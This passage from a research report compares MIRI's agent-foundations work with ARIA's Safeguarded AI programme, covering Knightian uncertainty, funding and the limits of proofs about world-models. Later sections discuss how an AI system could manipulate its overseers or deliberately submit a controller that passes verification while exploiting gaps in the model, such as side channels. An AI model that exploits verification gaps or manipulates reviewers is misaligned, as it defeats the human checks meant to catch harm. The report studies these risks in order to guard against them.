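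This makes MIRI's influence on TA1.1 harder to judge. ARIA knew of the agent foundations research and used it, but could have taken almost the same mathematics from computer science. The second discovery is still some evidence that the definition is natural, since researchers working on quite different problems arrived at it.

Unifying the two definitions requires dealing with infinite sets of outcomes, because Kosoy and Appel kept mostly to finite ones, while ARIA wanted models with infinitely many possible states. A closed set of contributions always has a worst member when there are finitely many outcomes, but when there are infinitely many, the worst case may be a limit that no member of the set reaches. ARIA suggested requiring the sets to be compact, a stronger condition that rules this out for continuous losses.

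Participants at a workshop in December 2023, before the programme opened, also raised the problem that the order of two unrelated steps can change the answer. Suppose one step tosses a fair coin and the other makes a Knightian choice of heads or tails. If the choice comes first, the probability that the two match is 50%, whatever the choice. If the toss comes first, the mathematics allows the choice to depend on it, so the probability of a match could be anything from 0 to 100%. This complicates building a large model out of independent parts. The participants asked whether giving each unknown a name would solve the problem. In May 2026, ARIA still said it wanted to build a framework for both kinds of uncertainty.

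TA1.1 did not need the rest of Kosoy and Appel's theory. An engineer who models a power grid decides where the AI controller goes, which sensors it reads and which switches it operates, and so in effect writes the bridge rules by hand. ARIA's illustrative limit on harm involves replacing the controller with one that does nothing, which is easy only because the model has a clear boundary between the controller and everything else. Naturalized induction is the problem of doing induction without that boundary. The monotonicity principle is no obstacle for ARIA either, because it restricts goals that depend on which computations the universe runs, and a limit on injuries can be stated without referring to those computations.

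### ARIA's money for agent foundations

ARIA cited Kosoy and also gave her a TA1.1 award, titled "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety". The title refers to her wider agenda, a mathematical theory of agents that learn. She hopes the theory will eventually allow proofs that an alignment method works under clearly stated assumptions.

ARIA lists the project under the Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), an organisation with roots in Israel. But ALTER (2024) explained in its end-of-year update that the contract was with AshGro, and that ALTER was a subcontractor that employed Kosoy. She also managed a team in the United States. ALTER reported "substantive progress" and expected more of the work to appear in publications and on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research.

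No public list of the results that ARIA paid for has turned up, and one would be hard to compile. Kosoy reported that her group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), had spent about $400,000 in a year, with money from ARIA, MIRI, two other grant-makers and a donor lottery. CORAL's current topics include how agents should reason about other agents and about their own thinking.

ARIA labels the TA1.1 project "closed", but this may mean only that the award ran its term, because ARIA had not lost interest in the research. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* page lists 15 "opportunity seeds", which are grants of up to £500,000 made outside its main programmes. Kosoy and CORAL hold one for the "Learning-theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda", and ARIA marks it active.

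ARIA's *Opportunity Seeds* (2025), the call for the first round of these grants, excluded any idea within the scope of Safeguarded AI. If the same rule applied to Kosoy's seed, it suggests that ARIA thought her agenda worth funding but saw at least part of it as outside TA1.1.

ARIA awarded another seed to Alfred Harwood of Dovetail Research, a group that works on agent foundations. A third went to Martin Biehl, Manuel Baltieri and Nathaniel Virgo for "Combining Physical and Intentional Stance for Safe AI". The intentional stance is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for explaining something's behaviour by attributing beliefs and goals to it, so the project appears close to MIRI's questions about what makes a physical system an agent. Together, these three projects could have received at most £1.5m. ARIA's list does not give individual amounts, but ARIA expected most seeds to be below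 the maximum.

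## What each side has said about the other's approach

We found no assessment of Safeguarded AI by MIRI, or of agent foundations by ARIA. People on each side have commented on the other's methods, but mostly as individuals and before the programme opened in 2024.

### MIRI on proofs and on Dalrymple's plan

In *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, explained what proofs can and cannot assure. His main example was encryption. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could efficiently break his encryption scheme could also factor large numbers efficiently. Cryptographers call such schemes "provably secure", which Muehlhauser thought misleading, because nobody has proved that factoring is hard. The formal requirements may also leave out something an attacker can do. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that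 Rabin's scheme was much easier to break if an attacker could trick the user into decrypting chosen messages. Other attackers use side channels, such as the power a computer draws or the radiation it gives off, which security proofs usually ignore. The proof may also be wrong. In 2009 cryptographers showed how to break a "provably secure" signature scheme, whose four-page proof contained an error that nobody had noticed.

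Muehlhauser thought the same limits applied to AI, where the specification would be even harder to get right because it involves philosophy. He still wanted proofs, writing that "if we prove it correct, it might work," whereas a system without a proof definitely would not.

Muehlhauser thought that when MIRI's Yudkowsky wrote about provable safety, he probably meant proofs about an AI system's internal structure, not about its behaviour in the physical world. ARIA mostly wants proofs about what a system does in a described part of the world. In a 2005 comment that Muehlhauser later added to the post, Yudkowsky said that proofs are valuable because, if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. He did not think proofs gave certainty, since the axioms might be inconsistent. Reliability over many steps matters for a system that keeps rewriting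 itself. If each rewrite had an independent 0.1% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 rewrites would be about 63%.

MIRI left program verification out of its 2014 agenda mainly because many researchers were already working on it, not because MIRI objected to the approach. Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that researchers could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, that would help with alignment in particular rather than AI in general, and that people could not safely delegate to AI systems.

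The most direct verdict on Dalrymple's ideas from a MIRI leader is a remark by Soares. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), Gabin Kolly and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's guide to an early version of the plan, quotes it without giving a source. Soares doubted that the technical hopes would work out, but he thought Dalrymple was "in the rare position of having technical hopes plus a plan" that might be feasible if they did. No direct comment by Yudkowsky has turned up, nor has any in the online supplement to his and Soares's book, but this does not show what either thinks of the programme now.

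### Dalrymple on agent foundations

Dalrymple published that early version in December 2022 as *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He has since said that ARIA's 2024 thesis made it largely outdated, but it contains his most direct comments on agent foundations. He wanted a "stop-gap" AI system that would prevent a catastrophe while people worked on the deeper philosophical problems.

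He thought infra-Bayesian physicalism, or something like it, was philosophically promising and probably necessary for an ambitious solution to alignment. But he didn't want to build the stop-gap on it, because he expected the resulting agents to pursue their goals without limits on scope and to be too aware of their own situation to satisfy cautious safety requirements. He also thought it would probably take more computation than drawing a boundary around the agent by hand. He held these views before the programme existed, and they give a reason for TA1.1's selective borrowing.

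Dalrymple also credited research by people at MIRI. He noted that sets of probability distributions were central to a 2013 result by Yudkowsky and three colleagues on consistent reasoning about one's own probabilities. He was optimistic about specifying safety largely because of Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant's work on "boundaries", a mathematical account of what separates a living thing or an organisation from its surroundings. An AI system might avoid most catastrophes if it never crossed these boundaries without permission.

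In the comments, Dalrymple asked himself how he would answer Soares. According to *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his forum posts, he first gave the language model GPT-3.5 some of Soares's criticisms of related ideas and had it respond to the plan in Soares's place. Its response was enthusiastic and raised no objections. Dalrymple then turned to Soares's comments on a proposal by the researcher Eric Drexler to divide work among separate AI services. Soares expected that either the services would be too weak to matter, or one of them would contain enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem.

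Dalrymple accepted that the part of his system that searches for a plan would be that intelligent. He relied on formal specifications and verification to keep it on target. He also accepted that he was going around the central problem, if that problem was to build a system to which humanity would happily defer forever. He called this a compromise, made because time was short and there had been too little theoretical progress.

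Another commenter replied that the central problem was the less ambitious one of building a system that gains a lot of new understanding, enough for some impressive real-world task, without killing people. Dalrymple answered that his plan mostly needed existing science, written down formally, and that the new ideas would come in engineering, where verification could check the results. This answer works only if people already know most of the relevant science. In another comment, Dalrymple estimated that the plan as a whole had about a 30% chance of working in time.

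### Can a proof about a model protect anyone?

MIRI and ARIA agree that a proof covers only what its model describes. Dalrymple once made this point as a criticism of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also wants AI to be provably beneficial. By 2022, Dalrymple had come to think that people could make good enough models. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an AI researcher who belongs to neither side, argued in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world-model only moves the safety problem, because someone must still show that the model matches the world. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

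In a 2024 position paper, Dalrymple, Ammann and others gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to approaches that combine a world-model, a specification and a verifier. Ammann later replied to Hatfield-Dodds and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The reply defended those approaches, not every use of formal methods in AI safety, and Ammann did not claim to speak for all the position paper's authors.

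The evolved oscillator in Soares and Fallenstein's agenda, a circuit that worked by amplifying signals from nearby computers, is a good test of this dispute. Suppose engineers had required a proof that the circuit would oscillate, using a model of the board with no outside signals. The proof would have failed and the engineers would have rejected the design, so the gap in the model would have done no harm. Suppose they had instead required a proof, using the same model, that nearby computers could not affect the circuit. This is true of every circuit in a model with no outside signals, so the proof would have succeeded even though the real board acted as a radio.

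An incomplete model is therefore most dangerous when the proof is meant to rule something out, as with ARIA's limits on harm. Dalrymple and ARIA have proposed several ways to reduce this danger.

One approach is to prove the limit for a whole set of models, so that only one of them has to be close to reality. If the engineers include an outside signal and leave its strength and source open, the proof has to cover the radio effect even if nobody has thought of a radio. But someone has to think of including outside signals. Kolly and Segerie say that the method helps with known unknowns that are hard to assign probabilities to, but does not solve the problem of unknown unknowns. Making the set larger also means that fewer useful systems will be safe in every model. Dalrymple thought the most likely way for his plan to fail was that it would produce an AI system that does nothing.

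Another safeguard is human review. A commenter on Dalrymple's 2022 plan objected that people are bad at evaluating formal statements even a few hundred lines long. Dalrymple was more hopeful. He thought the best descriptions might turn out to be short, and said that at least three people had reviewed every one of the billions of lines in Google's code. AI systems would help by searching for sequences of events that the model allows but people find surprising, or that meet the specification but people would hate. ARIA still wants tools like this to show reviewers hidden assumptions and awkward cases. Such searches are good at finding mistakes in what the model contains, but much worse at finding what it leaves out, because every example comes from the model.

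ARIA's 2026 thesis adds run-time monitoring, which checks whether observations of the real system are consistent with the model. A monitor on the oscillator's output would have recorded the expected signal until someone switched off the nearby computers. A monitor that measured radio waves would have detected the problem sooner, but only if someone had thought to install it. In other cases, an alarm might come too late to undo the harm.

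Dalrymple's other safeguard is to limit what the AI system does. In an August 2023 list of safety problems, quoted in the forum post *Safety First*, he proposed specifying only the absence of catastrophe and perhaps a few limited tasks, such as supplying clean water. He compared this to protecting someone's hearing by keeping music below 80 decibels, which requires no understanding of music. He also wanted systems to shut themselves down after a set time. These limits leave much less for the model to describe, but they also make the guarantee less useful. Joe Collman, an alignment researcher who thought the approach worth pursuing, asked whether a time limit would remove any guarantee about what happens afterwards. Dalrymple thought people could safely specify a task such as installing solar panels with robots that speak only from a script, but he acknowledged that tasks like this might not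 end the wider danger from AI.

ARIA's move towards software makes the models more exact, but they can still leave out physical effects that matter. Cryptographic software is one of ARIA's targets, and a proof that a program always computes the right answer does not protect against an attacker who measures the computer's power use. ARIA also wants to verify software together with models of the hardware that runs it. This could cover some of these side-channel attacks, but engineers would have to know which physical effects to include.

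Hatfield-Dodds is right that a world-model moves the problem, but the move can still be worthwhile. Once engineers discover the radio effect, they can add it to a written model and recheck every proof. They would have had to think about such threats anyway, and the model records which ones they considered. This case for world-models is weaker for AI systems much more capable than their reviewers. In a 2023 document for ARIA, Dalrymple argued that testing is not reliable enough because AI may exploit states of the world "beyond human experience or comprehension". In the same document, he expected people eventually to build auditable models that would cover everything human flourishing depends on. If AI can exploit states that people cannot comprehend, people will have trouble making sure that the model includes those states.

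### What can people safely delegate to AI?

Soares and Fallenstein gave two reasons not to delegate certain research to AI systems. The first was that programmers cannot safely give any AI problem to a highly intelligent system that has incentives to manipulate them, including the problem of removing those incentives. The second was that people might not understand the task well enough to delegate it. Someone who understands ideal Bayesian inference might be able to ask a very capable system for better approximations to it, but someone who had never heard of probability theory could only ask for "good ways to revise how confident you are about claims", and would have trouble judging the answer. Soares and Fallenstein still allowed that early smarter-than-human systems might do part of the work if people could trust the systems' research enough.

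People understand proof search very well, because a correct answer is one that the checker accepts. Dalrymple wanted to use algorithms in which an AI system's cleverness affects only how fast they run. In branch and bound, for example, a program proves a limit over a large range of cases by splitting the range until a cautious estimate for each piece is within the limit. An AI system can suggest where to split, and a bad suggestion wastes time but cannot make a false statement pass. Yudkowsky's 2005 comment was similar. He hoped that an AI system with the reasoning ability of a human mathematician could prove its own rewrites correct.

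To guard against manipulation, Dalrymple proposed restricting what a superintelligent system could tell people. It could argue only that a proposed controller, a much smaller network, meets the specification in the model. People would decide beforehand what they wanted, with help only from AI systems no smarter than humans.

This protects people from false proofs, but the AI system still chooses which controller to submit. Suppose 1,000 controllers would pass the check and five of them would cause harm in a way that the model leaves out. An AI system picking at random would choose a harmful one 0.5% of the time, but a hostile system that knew about the gap could choose one every time. A commenter on Dalrymple's 2022 plan warned that a system capable of finding such a controller would be "putting adversarial pressure on your theorem". A gap that would hardly matter in ordinary engineering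 can be serious when an untrusted AI system does the search.

As a partial answer, Dalrymple planned to train a new AI system entirely inside the written model, with no other knowledge of the world, so it could not deliberately exploit anything the model left out. ARIA's current approach lacks this protection where it uses existing language models, because they were trained on a great deal of text about the real world, including how side channels work.

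ARIA also wants AI systems to help write the models and specifications. The checker is much less useful for this, because it can confirm that a controller meets a specification but not that the specification matches what people intended. Soares and Fallenstein's worry about poorly understood tasks applies here. Dalrymple wanted several people to understand and approve every specification. He allowed AI assistants but warned that reading a language model's explanation was no substitute for understanding the formal text. Kolly and Segerie thought that writing a model on the scale of his original plan would require AI systems close to human-level general intelligence, so people would be relying on very capable assistants.

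MIRI leaders Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with OpenAI's plan, a variant of "use relatively unaligned AI to align AI", according to a post their colleague Rob Bensinger wrote on their behalf. They were not commenting on ARIA, which delegates differently because it has a way to check proofs without trusting the AI system that produced them. The same concern could still apply when AI helps with models and specifications.

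In its 2026 thesis, ARIA expects AI agents to be very useful without anyone having to trust them blindly, but acknowledges that their usefulness "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". It is monitoring whether alignment methods keep working as AI becomes more capable, and whether it should assume that the leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. Soares had argued earlier that alignment would not keep up when an AI system's abilities suddenly became much more general, and that most research proposals neglected this problem. If he is right, ARIA's checker could still reject false proofs, but its reviewers might lose trustworthy AI help with everything the checker cannot verify.

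Dalrymple seems to have become much less worried. *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform* reports that Dalrymple now thinks current models are coming to understand a natural concept of goodness, and that it would be good on balance for them to improve themselves. This is a second-hand account of one person's opinion. ARIA's thesis, which Ammann wrote, still treats the reliability of future models as an open question.
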